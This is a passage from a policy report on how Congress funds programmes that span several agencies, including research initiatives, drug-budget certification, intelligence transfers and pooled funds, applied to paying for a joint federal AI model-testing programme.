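| Environmental Protection Agency | 5.5 | 6.8 | 24.8 | Interior and Environment |
| Total | 809.8 | 1,024.1 | 3,678.9 | |

Each subcommittee could use these figures as a public benchmark for its own agency, although appropriators could provide less. The figures also reflect Congress's priorities for the programme. The Environmental Protection Agency, the only one of the five agencies whose main job is to regulate pollution and harmful substances, had less than 1% of the total.

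According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the act's recommended funding amounts ended with fiscal 2008, and Congress did not enact later bills to renew it. The programme continued because many of the act's other provisions have no end date. It still published a yearly report for fiscal 2021, the *NNI FY21 Budget Supplement*.

Congress created the government's joint computing research programme in 1991 and recommended amounts for the National Science Foundation and NASA only up to fiscal 1996. It deleted those expired amounts in 2017 but left the agencies' duties in place, according to notes in the U.S. Code. One of NIST's duties is to develop benchmark tests for information technology systems and software, which is similar to CAISI's work on AI models.

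### The quantum and AI laws

The *National Quantum Initiative Act* (2018) requires a ten-year programme of research on computers, sensors and networks that rely on quantum physics, with two five-year strategic plans. It puts NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department jointly in charge of the coordinating subcommittee.

The act's funding clauses differ from those for nanotechnology. For fiscal years 2019 to 2023, they told the head of each agency to allocate money "up to" a stated figure:

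- NIST could spend up to $80 million a year.
- The National Science Foundation could spend up to $10 million a year on each of two to five research centres, or $50 million at most.
- The Energy Department could spend up to $25 million a year on each of two to five centres, or $125 million at most.

The three ceilings add up to $255 million a year, but the money had to come from whatever Congress had already appropriated to each agency. If NIST's appropriation did not grow, its director could fund quantum research only by taking money from other NIST work. The clause allowed NIST "up to" $80 million and set no minimum, so a director who was short of money could legally have spent much less. A similar clause for AI testing would give CAISI a legal mandate but little protection from budget cuts.

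The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence policy act. For fiscal years 2021 to 2025, it authorised about $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $390 million for NIST.

One purpose of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* is to coordinate AI research among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. But the law gives the Initiative no power to direct an intelligence agency's activities or resources. Its committee could discuss a joint research plan with the National Security Agency, but could not make the agency set aside staff or computers for it.

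| Programme | Money by agency in the law | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project (1988 agreement) | No joint law | Completed in 2003 |
| Global change (1990) | Plan estimates spending, with no sums for each agency | None |
| Nanotechnology (2003) | $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years | None for the programme; amounts ended with fiscal 2008 |
| Quantum (2018) | Up to $255 million a year from three agencies' existing appropriations | Coordination provisions end on 21 December 2029, unless the President continues the activities |
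| AI (2020) | About $6.3 billion over five years, mostly for the National Science Foundation | 1 January 2031 |

### Who pays for the coordination office

These laws pool very little money. When agencies share a cost, it is usually that of the coordination office, which organises meetings, writes plans and collects budget figures. Because of the ban on joint financing, the wording of the funding clause matters even for such a small office.

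The 2003 nanotechnology act provides for the office to receive "interagency funding" under section 631 of a fiscal 2003 spending act, but has no formula for dividing the cost. Congress seems to have had doubts about this arrangement, because it gave the director of the White House science office 90 days to report how much money the nanotechnology office needed, whether the existing funding method was adequate and what he had done to make the funding stable. The funding clause is still in the U.S. Code.

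The *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), which the House passed that year, would have changed how the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office was funded. Each participating agency would have paid a share of the office's budget equal to its share of the whole programme's budget in the previous year. The bill never became law.

The computing programme, NITRD, charges each member agency in proportion to its average reported investment over five years, with a minimum of $25,000. Agencies may join many of its activities without becoming members, so some can benefit from the office without paying for it. Only members can approve the office's budget or hold its leadership posts, which gives an agency that cares about the programme a reason to pay.

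| Programme | How the law or programme pays for coordination |
|---|---|
| Global change | One agency employs the executive secretary |
| Nanotechnology | Agencies contribute, but the act sets no formula |
| Computing | Members pay in proportion to five years of reported investment |
| Quantum | Agencies provide staff and money, and the director of the White House science office decides the amounts |
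| AI | The White House science office sends Congress a yearly cost estimate with contributions the agencies have agreed |

The quantum clause gives the clearest authority of the three newer laws. In it, Congress says the agencies "shall" make the money available, which probably meets the requirement for specific approval to finance a body from more than one agency. One official also decides each agency's share, which prevents a long argument over it. Under the AI clause, agencies are expected to contribute, but the funding depends on their agreement. If one refused, the science office would have no obvious way to make it pay.

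Under the proportional rule in the 2008 bill, three agencies that spend $100 million, $60 million and $40 million on a joint programme would pay 50%, 30% and 20% of the cost of their coordination office. If the office costs $4 million a year, they would pay $2 million, $1.2 million and $0.8 million.

- Agency A pays 50% × $4 million = $2.0 million.
- Agency B pays 30% × $4 million = $1.2 million.
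- Agency C pays 20% × $4 million = $0.8 million.

If Congress gives Agency C no programme money the following year, the agency will still owe $0.8 million, because the charge depends on the previous year's budget. But it may have no appropriation that it can lawfully use to pay, which could leave the office with $3.2 million. A year later, the other two agencies would pay the whole $4 million. Basing the charge on a five-year average of each agency's budget would make the change more gradual.

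| | Agency A ($m) | Agency B ($m) | Agency C ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original charge | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Charge in the year after the cut, based on the previous year | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Charge in the year after the cut, based on a five-year average | 2.08 | 1.25 | 0.67 |

Using the average protects Agencies A and B from a sudden increase, but Agency C still owes $0.67 million after its programme has lost its funding. A formula also gives agencies a reason to report less spending, but few budget officers would go to much trouble to do so, because in the original example reporting another $1 million would raise Agency C's charge by only about $16,000.

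A law of this type would let the four testing agencies split the cost of their $8 million secretariat, with each paying $2 million if their programme budgets were equal. CAISSI's share would still come out of the $10 million that pays for its tests, unless Congress added money to cover it.

### What a budget crosscut does

Most of these programmes produce a budget crosscut, a table that adds up what several agencies plan to spend on one subject. The U.S. Code's *Budget coordination* sets out one of the more detailed procedures, for the global change programme. Each year the programme's committee gives the agencies general guidance. Each agency then attaches a report to its budget request that lists each item of its global change research, the amount requested for it, and whether it contributes directly or indirectly to the programme. The President must let the committee comment on the agencies'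 estimates, and identifies the programme's items in the budget he sends to Congress.

The committee can tell the President that one agency has asked for too little, but it cannot change the request. The appropriations subcommittees then divide the money within their own bills. The Congressional Research Service says the computing programme's budget is likewise "not a single, centralized source of funds". Staff calculate it by adding up the relevant parts of each agency's appropriation.

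Agencies' spending can diverge widely within one crosscut. Between 2001 and 2008 the computing programme's total rose from about $1.8 billion to $3.3 billion, while NASA's part fell from $177 million to $72 million. Changes in how NASA classified its research may explain some of the fall. But even if all of it was a real cut, the coordination office could not have made up NASA's loss with money from the Defense Department, whose reported spending had quadrupled.

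The nanotechnology, quantum and AI laws also require the agencies' committee to propose to OMB a coordinated budget for the whole programme. This could help an OMB examiner notice, for example, that CISA had left its $10 million for AI warnings out of its request. But OMB can reject the committee's proposal, and Congress can reject the one OMB makes.

In 2007, a National Research Council committee reviewed the global change programme, which then had a different name, and found that the programme was held back because its leaders lacked authority to move money among the agencies. This was still a problem after seventeen years of plans and budget crosscuts.

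Crosscuts can also be inaccurate, because agencies decide which of their projects to count. GAO reported in 2008 that 22 of the 119 projects agencies listed as nanotechnology safety research in fiscal 2006 were mainly about something else, so the list overstated how much the government was doing to study the risks. In a crosscut for frontier AI, an agency could similarly count building a chatbot for its own staff as "AI security" if the work included a few security tests.

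The 2008 House bill would have required a separate plan for nanotechnology safety research, listing the funding for each main objective, the agency providing it and estimates for the next three years. This would have made it harder for agencies to hide a funding gap within a large total. The official in charge could still only have encouraged agencies to spend enough and monitored whether they did.

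A crosscut is also less useful when it comes out late. The AI law requires the programme's annual report within 90 days after the President's budget request. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), which combined the AI and computing figures, came out on 27 November 2024, almost two months after fiscal 2025 had begun. By then the subcommittees had drafted most of their bills. The figures could still help with negotiations over a late final law, or with the following year's requests.

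Congress can also lose interest in the reports. The global change act originally required a yearly account of the committee's activities, but a later law ended that requirement in 2000. Losing the report may not matter much to research, but it would matter more to AI oversight, because a yearly list of which agencies had paid for their part would be one of the few ways Congress could notice that the programme had stopped working.

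### How far research experience applies to oversight

The joint research programmes have lasted, which is some evidence that agencies with separate budgets can cooperate for decades, but weaker evidence that they could run a testing programme in which every agency has an essential part.

Research agencies can usually divide their work into projects that continue separately. The National Quantum Initiative, for example, includes 14 national research centres. If a cut to the National Science Foundation closed one of them, scientists might lose useful results, but the Energy Department's centres could go on with their own experiments. If CISA's part in the testing programme is indispensable, a cut to CISA could stop the whole programme.

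The statutory programmes have had more trouble with joint research that depends on shared equipment. The global change act requires the research plan to include worldwide measurements. This requirement did not prevent the agencies running NPOESS from dropping climate instruments in 2006, because the global change committee had no money to pay for them.

Delay also usually does less harm to research than to model testing. A physicist whose grant arrives in March instead of October can often do the same experiment later, but a model test has to fit the developer's release date. Setting a deadline for the test in law doesn't ensure that four subcommittees will provide the money by then.

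Research money also has many local supporters. The universities and national laboratories that receive it can tell their members of Congress what their districts would lose from a cut. A warning that prevents an attack on a water system may benefit far more people, but few of them will know that CISA's testing budget contributed to it. The spillover problem is therefore likely to be worse for oversight than for a research programme whose agencies all want new grants to award.

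Some of the work behind AI oversight resembles ordinary research. CAISI could develop better ways to measure a model's cyber abilities while an Energy Department laboratory studied how to test what a model knows about nuclear weapons. Each could publish or share its methods even if the other lost its funding for a year. A law modelled on the National Quantum Initiative Act would suit that work fairly well, because it could set a common research plan and let the agencies share a small office.

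The same law would help less with tests that need several agencies at once. It could give CISA a permanent duty to take part and require it to report its spending every year. But that duty alone would not have funded any analysts during the 76 days in early 2026 when CISA's department had no regular funding.

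## Coordinators with legal power over several agencies' budgets

The officials who coordinate the joint research programmes can complain that an agency has requested too little, but they can't make it request more. In three other fields, Congress has given one official a legal role in several agencies' budgets. The National Cyber Director reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets and advises on them. The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, the "drug czar", can tell an agency to ask for more money and can refuse to certify its budget if it doesn't. The Director of National Intelligence decides what goes into the combined intelligence budget and can later move limited sums between agencies.

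| | National Cyber Director | Drug office director | Director of National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over requests | Reviews them and advises agency heads | Tells agencies what to add, then certifies or rejects the result | Determines the combined budget |
| Who can overrule the coordinator | Agency heads, OMB and the President | OMB and the President | The President |
| Control after Congress appropriates | None | Approves larger shifts of money and can direct when agencies spend | Directs how OMB releases the money and approves shifts |
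| Transfers between agencies | None | Up to 3% of the giving agency's drug money, if both agencies agree | Less than $150 million and less than 5% of the giving agency's intelligence money in a year, or more if its department head agrees |

Congress can change the final amounts in all three fields.

### Advice on cybersecurity budgets

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in a defence policy act that became law on 1 January 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the Director reviews the relevant agencies' annual budget proposals and advises the agency heads whether the proposals fit national cyber policy. The agency heads keep all their existing authority. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that the Director can recommend changes to a budget but cannot force an agency to make them.

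OMB gave the review more force under President Biden. In July 2024, OMB's director and the cyber director sent departments a joint list of cybersecurity priorities for fiscal 2026 (Young and Coker, 2024, *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget*). Departments had to fit the priorities within the totals OMB had given them. The two offices would then review the requests together and look for gaps, and OMB would tell each department whether its request was adequate. OMB had announced the same joint review a year earlier in *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget* (2023).

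A department that could safely ignore the cyber director would be more reluctant to ignore OMB, which could change the department's budget request anyway. Harry Coker, the director who signed the 2024 memorandum, still wanted something stronger. As he left office, he said agencies needed "budget direction" as well as guidance, according to Matishak (2025) in *‘We have to prioritize cybersecurity’ within federal budgets, outgoing cyber czar says*.

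Once Congress has appropriated the money, the director has no control over it. If other agencies agree, he can borrow their staff for up to three years without reimbursing the agencies. By law, these loans do not count as an augmentation of his office's appropriation, so he avoids the legal problem that CAISSI would have with a borrowed analyst.

The President's fiscal 2027 request shows that a review can do little to protect an agency the White House wants to cut. The request would lower cybersecurity spending across the civilian agencies from about $12.5 billion to $12.2 billion and take $707 million from CISA, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. The agreement described in FedScoop's *Executive branch budget pact includes IT investments, less for DOGE* gave the director's own office $20 million for fiscal 2026, and the new request would cut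 that by $3 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *America’s Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem*. Sean Cairncross, the director at the time, may have argued against the cuts in private, but he had no legal means of stopping them.

### How the drug office certifies budgets

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy in 1988 to write a national strategy and oversee the agencies that carry it out. In fiscal 2010 the government allocated about $22 billion to drug control across 49 departments, agencies and programmes. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* sets out the yearly budget procedure.

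1. By 1 July, the director tells departments what they should include in their next budget request and in the four after that.
2. Each agency sends the director its proposed drug budget when it sends the proposal to its own superiors, before OMB sees it. If an activity also serves other purposes, the agency must estimate and document the share that goes to drug control.
3. The director replies in writing. If the request is too small, the reply lists the funding and projects that would make it adequate.
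4. The agency head must include those amounts in the submission to OMB, with a statement of how the change affects the agency's other work.
5. The director checks the submission, certifies or "decertifies" it, and sends Congress the decision along with the earlier recommendations.
6. OMB and the President decide what goes into the President's budget. The director can appeal to them for more.

The fourth step gives the drug office a power the cyber director lacks, because the law requires an agency to ask OMB for the extra money. The request doesn't raise the total OMB will allow the department, so the money may have to come from the department's other work.

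After Congress appropriates money, an agency needs the director's approval before it asks Congress for permission to shift more than $5 million, or more than 10% of a programme or account. If the director doesn't answer within 30 days, the request counts as approved. An agency head can appeal a refusal to the President.

The director can also use a fund control notice to tell an agency when to commit its drug money and on what activities. The notice can't contradict a statute or a specific appropriation. An official who disobeys it may be suspended without pay or fired.

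The power to transfer money between agencies is narrower. The director can move up to 3% of an agency's drug money to another agency, but only if the heads of both agree. Congress must receive notice first, and it can restrict the power further in any year's spending act.

### The refusal of 1997

In November 1997 the drug office's director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Defense Department's drug budget for fiscal 1999 because he wanted another $141 million in it. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight* lists items including $30 million more for the National Guard's work on the Mexican border and $24 million more to train Mexican officials.

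The law already required departments to comply with the director's recommendations before they sent their budgets to OMB, but the Defense Department did not. Defense Secretary William Cohen called the demand "excessive", according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997), and a White House spokesman said the OMB review would settle the matter quietly.

The department's drug budget later rose significantly, but only after McCaffrey had appealed to OMB and the President. He could use the refusal to bring the dispute to them, but it was not enough to win it. McCaffrey was also a retired general with a cabinet seat, and another coordinator might have found it harder to get the President's attention.

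GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) follows the Defense Department and three other agencies through that year's process. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Customs Service both asked for less in the autumn than they had in the summer, and the office still certified their budgets. The agency that funds drug treatment also lowered its request and left out the office's recommendations, but the office certified its budget after the two reached a compromise. Certification did not increase the amount the President proposed for any of these three agencies.

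The office's analysts told GAO that they judged requests against the national strategy, the director's list of projects and recent funding trends. Internal memoranda described the result as a collective opinion rather than a technical analysis. Officials also said a range of totals could be adequate for one agency, so a smaller request could pass if it still covered the main programmes. This flexibility makes agreement easier but also lets the office avoid many difficult decisions.

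### Whether certification became routine

The drug office told GAO in 2011 that the Defense budget for fiscal 1999 was the only one it had ever decertified. In that year's cycle it issued 14 decisions, covering about 93% of the proposed drug budget. If it issued 14 decisions every year for 20 years, it would have decertified one budget out of 280.

The low number of refusals is weak evidence that certification does nothing. The summer review exists so that agencies can correct their requests before the formal decision, and a credible threat of refusal would also keep the number low. Officials at the drug office said the power gave them valuable leverage in negotiations, but they had an interest in saying so. Two agencies cut their requests and still passed, which suggests that the threat was often mild.

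For *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011), GAO asked six agencies about the office's budget certification process. At least four called it somewhat or very effective for purposes such as identifying priorities or securing enough money for the national drug control strategy. GAO chose mainly the agencies with the largest drug budgets, so their answers may not represent those of other agencies. It also did not compare the agencies' funding with what they would have received without certification.

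Timing was the most common complaint. Some agencies said the director's guidance and written reviews came too late to affect their first drafts. Even guidance that arrives on 1 July may be late for a budget officer who collects proposals in early summer. The drug office planned to send both documents earlier.

The process also depends on a current strategy and a settled list of what counts as drug control. The first Trump administration published no national drug strategy in 2017 or 2018, so the office had no current plan to judge requests against. In 2011, the office added 18 agencies or programmes to the budgets it reviewed. An AI coordinator would face similar disputes about what to count, such as how much of CISA's general work for water companies was AI oversight.

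### The intelligence budget

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004, after the failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001. For fiscal 2024, it appropriated $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $29.8 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The director determines the budget request for the national programme, which covers intelligence that serves the whole government, but only participates when the Defense Secretary develops the request for the military programme.

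Under section 3024 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the director starts the year's budget work by giving departments and agencies guidance based on the President's priorities. They send back proposals, and the director decides what the combined national budget will contain. The director then presents it to the President with any comments from the department heads, who can object in writing but can't substitute a different amount.

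The director keeps considerable control over the national programme's money after Congress appropriates it. OMB must release the money at the director's "exclusive direction", although it still passes through the departments that contain the agencies. Those departments' budget officers must pass it on promptly. If an officer disobeys the law or the director's instructions, the director must report it to the President and Congress within 15 days of finding out.

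Agencies also need the director's approval to move money within the national programme, unless they follow procedures the director has set. The director can start a transfer if it meets these conditions:

- OMB approves, and the director has consulted the affected department heads.
- The money goes to a higher-priority intelligence activity.
- The move meets an emerging need or makes the work more effective or efficient.
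- The total taken from a department or agency in one fiscal year stays below $150 million and below 5% of its money in the national programme.
- The move does not end an acquisition programme, such as the purchase of a satellite.
- The money does not go into the contingency reserves of the director or the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

The head of the affected department can waive the limits on the amount and on ending acquisitions. For the CIA, its own director decides. An agency with $2 billion in the programme could lose almost $100 million without its department's consent. Above $3 billion, the $150 million limit is lower than the 5% limit, so an agency with $10 billion could lose at most about 1.5% without that consent.

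Transferred money takes on the expiry date of the account that receives it, while money another agency provides through an Economy Act order keeps its original date. A transfer could therefore give an AI testing team more time to use the money than an order would.

Most transfers must stay within the national programme, but money can go to other departments for shared intelligence systems or to outside programmes that fill critical gaps in intelligence sharing. Jay Clayton, who also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, could not use these transfers to pay for CAISSI's ordinary model tests.

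### The Defense Department's hold on intelligence money

The 9/11 Commission had recommended that Congress appropriate the intelligence money to the new director. Congress instead kept most of it in the Defense bill and left the largest technical agencies in the Defense Department. The secret fiscal 2013 budget request that Edward Snowden leaked totalled $52.6 billion. About $21 billion of that was for two Defense Department agencies, the National Security Agency and the agency that runs spy satellites.

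The Defense Secretary also has a legal duty that can conflict with the director's plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program*, he must ensure that the department's intelligence agencies have enough money to meet the department's needs and to do any work they perform for the whole government. The 2004 act, as reproduced in the U.S. Code, told the President to implement the director's powers in a way that "does not abrogate" the department heads' statutory responsibilities. A Defense official who disagrees with the director can cite both provisions.

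In 2010 the intelligence director, James Clapper, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates agreed in principle to take the national intelligence programme out of the Defense budget. House appropriators opposed the move, which would have changed how Congress organised its spending bills, and the money stayed in the Defense budget.

There is little evidence on how directors have used their budget power. Agencies keep most details of their transfers secret, so outsiders cannot count them or compare the results. The director's inspector general reported in 2008 that many intelligence employees, including senior officials, could not clearly explain the office's role. The finding suggests the new powers took time to affect how agencies worked, but it doesn't show how much those powers changed spending.

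### What the three powers would do for the testing programme

Suppose Congress again funds the other three agencies' $10 million shares of the testing programme but not CISA's, and every assessment needs all four agencies. CISA's stage costs $250,000 per assessment, so how much money a coordinator can move to CISA determines how many assessments are completed. The table applies each percentage to the agencies' testing money and assumes that Congress has allowed transfers to CISA.

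| Coordinator's power | Money moved to CISA | Assessments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | None | 0 |
| Up to 3% from each of the other agencies, if all agree | $0.9 million | 3 |
| Less than 5% from each, without their consent | Just under $1.5 million | 5 |
| No percentage limit, if the department heads agree | $7.5 million | 30 |

In the last case, the three funded agencies each give up $2.5 million, which leaves all four with $7.5 million each. The programme then completes 30 assessments instead of none. Transferring a small percentage of the programme's small budget can't replace one agency's missing share. If the 5% applied to each agency's whole budget, as it does to intelligence money, the larger agencies could easily cover CISA's share.

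Congress could still block the transfer, because both the drug and intelligence laws make transfers subject to the annual spending acts. Defense spending acts, for example, usually bar the Defense Department from using its general transfer power for an item that Congress has refused to fund. A coordinator could therefore more easily restore money that the Homeland Security subcommittee left out by mistake than money it cut deliberately.

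### How far budget power makes coordination work

Supporters of budget power can point to the 1997 dispute, in which the Defense Department eventually got more money for drug control. A coordinator who formally reviews budgets also has a reason to look every year for gaps that OMB's separate examiners might miss, before OMB settles the departments' totals.

The same dispute shows how much a coordinator depends on the President. The OMB director and the President, the two officials who could settle the dispute, could have raised the Defense budget without a certificate. If the President wants to cut an agency, as President Trump did with CISA in his fiscal 2027 request, a coordinator who works for him is unlikely to defend it for long.

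Departments can also wait for a coordinator to leave or lose legal power. In November 2026 the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Excluding acting directors, she was the fourth person it had chosen for the post in just over five years. The drug office's legal powers expired at the end of September 2010, and Congress did not restore them until October 2018, although it kept funding the office. Officials who know that a coordinator may soon lose the job or those powers have less reason to change a long-term plan.

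Appropriators can ignore the combined budget, but they don't always provide less than it proposes. For fiscal 1999, Congress provided $17.9 billion for drug control, $816 million more than the President had requested. All four agencies that GAO studied received increases. But the total included about $844 million in emergency money, without which Congress would have provided slightly less than the request. Drug control also had strong support in both parties, which a small AI testing programme might not have.

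An AI coordinator would lack one of the intelligence director's advantages, because the Defense subcommittees handle most of the intelligence money, while funding for frontier AI work is spread over five bills. The drug office's practice of sending its findings to Congress may therefore be more useful for AI than its power to refuse certification. If a missing $10 million would leave another $30 million of testing unfinished, the coordinator could at least explain this in a letter to the subcommittee that could restore the money.

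## Pooled funds and fees paid by industry

A coordinator working with separate appropriations can usually move only a small part of them. A pooled fund puts the money in one account from the beginning. Congress creates the account by statute and authorizes its use for the work of several agencies, so the payments do not break the rule against augmentation. Congress can also let an agency charge the companies it regulates, either to fill a pooled fund or to pay for the agency's own work.

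### How a pooled fund works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has one of the simpler pooled funds. The committee has nine voting member agencies, led by the Treasury, and reviews whether foreign purchases of American companies and property threaten national security. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, and Congress established its fund in 2018. The Department of the Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027 describes how money moves through the fund.

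1. The 2018 statute creates the account and puts the Treasury Secretary in charge of it as the committee's chair.
2. Congress appropriates $21 million a year, and filing fees from investors repay up to the whole amount.
3. The Secretary decides how much each member agency receives and notifies both Appropriations Committees in advance.
4. The Treasury transfers the money to the member's own account, where it adds to the member's other funds.
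5. The member can use the money only for CFIUS work, but has no deadline for spending it.

Auditors can then check the results, as they can with any appropriation. Other pooled funds follow the same broad sequence but differ in where the money comes from and how many people must agree before an agency can spend it.

| Fund | Money in | Who approves the spending | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS Fund | $21 million a year, offset by filing fees | Treasury Secretary, after notice to both Appropriations Committees | None |
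| Joint medical facility fund | Transfers from Veterans Affairs and Defense health accounts | The two departments, within limits set in spending acts | Mostly one year |
| Global Security Contingency Fund | At least 20% from State and the rest from Defense | Both secretaries, with congressional approval for Defense's transfers | None for projects that start in time |
| Technology Modernization Fund | About $1.1 billion net from Congress in fiscal 2018–2025, plus repayments | A seven-member board, the General Services Administration and OMB | None for the money, but authority for new projects ends on 11 December 2026 |

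### Who receives the CFIUS money

The Treasury introduced the filing fee in 2020 through an interim rule, *Filing Fees for Notices of Certain Investments in the United States*. Deals worth less than $500,000 carry no fee, and the fee rises with the value of the deal to $300,000 for deals of $750 million or more. Companies that file a short declaration instead of a full notice pay nothing.

The fees make the fund easier for appropriators to support. If investors pay the expected $21 million, the net appropriation is zero, and the Financial Services subcommittee does not have to cut anything else to stay under its ceiling. If fees fall short because there are fewer large deals, taxpayers cover the difference.

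Most of the money stays at the Treasury. From fiscal 2021 to 2025, the Treasury's own CFIUS work received $85.6 million and the other members received $8.5 million, about 9% of the total. The fiscal 2025 plan set aside $5 million for the other members, but they received only $3.7 million. In an earlier year, OMB lowered the amount set aside for them from $5 million to $1.97 million, according to *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States Fund* on OpenOMB, a public database of OMB's decisions on releasing money.

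It is unclear from these figures whether the Treasury was reluctant to share or the other agencies asked for little. The fund mostly helps the other agencies with things like connecting to the Treasury's case-management system. The Treasury has encouraged members to request their own money for the committee's growing workload, so an Energy Department official who reviews a foreign purchase still depends largely on the Energy and Water bill for funding.

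### Two health-care funds

The Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) share money for health care through two funds. The smaller one pays for projects that both departments can use. When it began, each secretary had to contribute at least $15 million a year from fiscal 2004 to 2007, according to *DOD and VA Health Care*, and a joint working group ran it. Congress has kept renewing the fund, and a recent spending act still required at least $15 million from VA's medical accounts.

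A legal minimum contribution helps prevent matching cuts like those that damaged the joint weather satellite programme, but it doesn't ensure that the projects it funds are useful. In 2006, GAO's *VA and DOD Health Care* found that the departments lacked useful measures of whether their sharing of health resources worked.

The larger fund pays for the Captain James A. Lovell Federal Health Care Center in North Chicago. In 2010 the departments merged a VA hospital and a Navy clinic there into one organization with a single management, workforce and budget. For fiscal 2025 Congress let VA move up to $456.5 million into the fund from four of its medical accounts, according to OpenOMB's *Joint DOD-VA Medical Facility Demonstration Fund*. The Defense Department contributes from its own health account.

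The centre therefore has a single budget but needs two appropriations bills. Congress approved VA's fiscal 2025 contribution in March 2024, almost seven months before the fiscal year began, because it funds most VA medical care a year ahead. It doesn't approve the Defense Department's contribution until it passes the annual Defense bill.

GAO found that the centre's governance, which included leaders from both departments, had helped resolve disputes among local managers. But the departments had no specific criteria for choosing its director, who comes from VA, or its deputy director, who comes from the Navy. GAO warned that this could make future cooperation harder.

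In a later review, the departments considered returning to separate staffs and budgets in a shared building. GAO's *Federal Health Care Center* (2017) examined that review and called for better information on the centre's operations and efficiency. The departments kept the single budget. GAO noted in 2022 that the centre began as a five-year demonstration that planners hoped would become a national model. In fiscal 2026 it was still receiving money through the demonstration fund.

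### Fourteen steps to train foreign forces

Congress created the Global Security Contingency Fund for fiscal 2012 as a four-year pilot. The State and Defense Departments were to pool money to train and equip foreign security forces when a threat emerged too quickly for the normal budget cycle. State had to provide at least 20% of a project's cost, which gave it a stake in projects that the much richer Defense Department could have funded alone.

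The minimum share also limited the fund's size. For fiscal 2014 Congress let State contribute up to $25 million and Defense up to $200 million. Since State's $25 million had to be at least a fifth of the total, the two could pool no more than $125 million:

$25 million ÷ 0.20 = $125 million, of which Defense could provide $100 million.

The other $100 million that Congress had authorised from Defense was unusable unless State could find more money.

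GAO's *Building Partner Capacity* (2014) describes the 14-step approval process, which the departments wrote down in March 2014 after working on their first projects. A committee of officials from both departments selects a proposal, and a steering group then has up to 60 days to write a detailed plan. The American ambassador endorses the plan, the steering group approves it, and the fund's staff check it. The Secretary of State approves it with the Defense Secretary's agreement.

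The departments then notify Congress and wait 30 days. Defense also needs written approval from the defence committees and subcommittees before it can move its money. The money goes through three transfers before the officials who run the project can use it.

The first five projects started an average of about eight months late, assuming they kept to the dates planned in September 2014. Four of them took an average of about 2.1 years to get from the first idea to the first training. This was slow for a fund that Congress had created for emerging threats.

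One of the smallest projects, a $3.5 million plan to train special forces in Bangladesh, took two years to start its first course. Officials identified the need in August 2012, and Congress approved the Defense transfer that November. The departments sent their notice to start work in April 2013, and approval came in August. Training began in August 2014, 14 months after the planned date.

The two departments had sent Congress separate documents with different levels of detail, and Congress told them to coordinate better and resubmit the notices. Officials also blamed some of the delay on the risk of election unrest in Bangladesh, fighting in Libya and a typhoon in the Philippines, which were unrelated to the fund. GAO didn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

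A later project suggests the process could move faster. Officials proposed training for Ukraine's national guard in May 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and had all the approvals by September. Written guidance was in place by then, and both departments considered the war urgent, so it's unclear which did more to speed up the approvals.

Officials at three regional military commands told GAO that the long process made them reluctant to propose projects. GAO recommended that the departments set a time range for projects and track progress against it. State rejected setting a time range because it wanted flexibility, and Defense partly agreed with the recommendation. At the start of one later year, the fund had $16.9 million uncommitted.

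### The Technology Modernization Fund

The Technology Modernization Fund lends agencies money to replace old computer systems. Congress created it in 2017. It is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's property and purchasing. An agency sends a proposal to a board of seven officials, led by the government's chief information officer at OMB and including one from CISA. If the board approves, GSA and the agency consult OMB and sign an agreement on how the agency will use and repay the money.

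Agencies normally have five years to repay, and their repayments fund new projects. After Congress added $1 billion in a 2021 pandemic relief act, GSA accepted partial repayment for many projects, and GAO confirmed in a 2022 decision that GSA could do so. In February 2024 GSA set a normal minimum repayment of 50%, and in May 2025 it began to favour full repayment.

By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects at 40 agencies and offices, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). One of them, NIST's "Improving AI Safety for a Smarter Future", was awarded $10 million in 2024, about as much as CAISSI receives in a year.

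| Measure, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects that expected savings | 24 |
| Total savings they expected | About $1.06 billion |
| Savings achieved so far | About $13.5 million |
| Projects that never expected savings | 37 |
| Projects cancelled with no further savings expected | 7 |

Agencies expect 98% of the total savings to come from projects that will finish saving money in fiscal 2027 or later, so the small savings so far are not very alarming. But VA has already cut its estimate for one project from $210 million to $35 million. If nothing else changed, that would lower the expected total from $1.06 billion to about $885 million, two-thirds of it from a single Agriculture Department network.

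GAO could judge six finished projects against their targets. Two had met their targets or were on track to meet them, and the other four were not. The housing department expected to save $48.2 million by moving an old system to newer computers, but higher costs during and after the move eliminated the savings.

GSA objected that GAO counted only actual reductions in spending, not costs that agencies had avoided. The fund's acting director, Jessie Posilkin, has claimed about $12 billion in savings and efficiency gains, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Groups Urge Senate Appropriators to Extend TMF Authorization*. That is almost 900 times GAO's figure. Avoided costs can be real, but measuring them requires estimating what agencies would have spent without the project.

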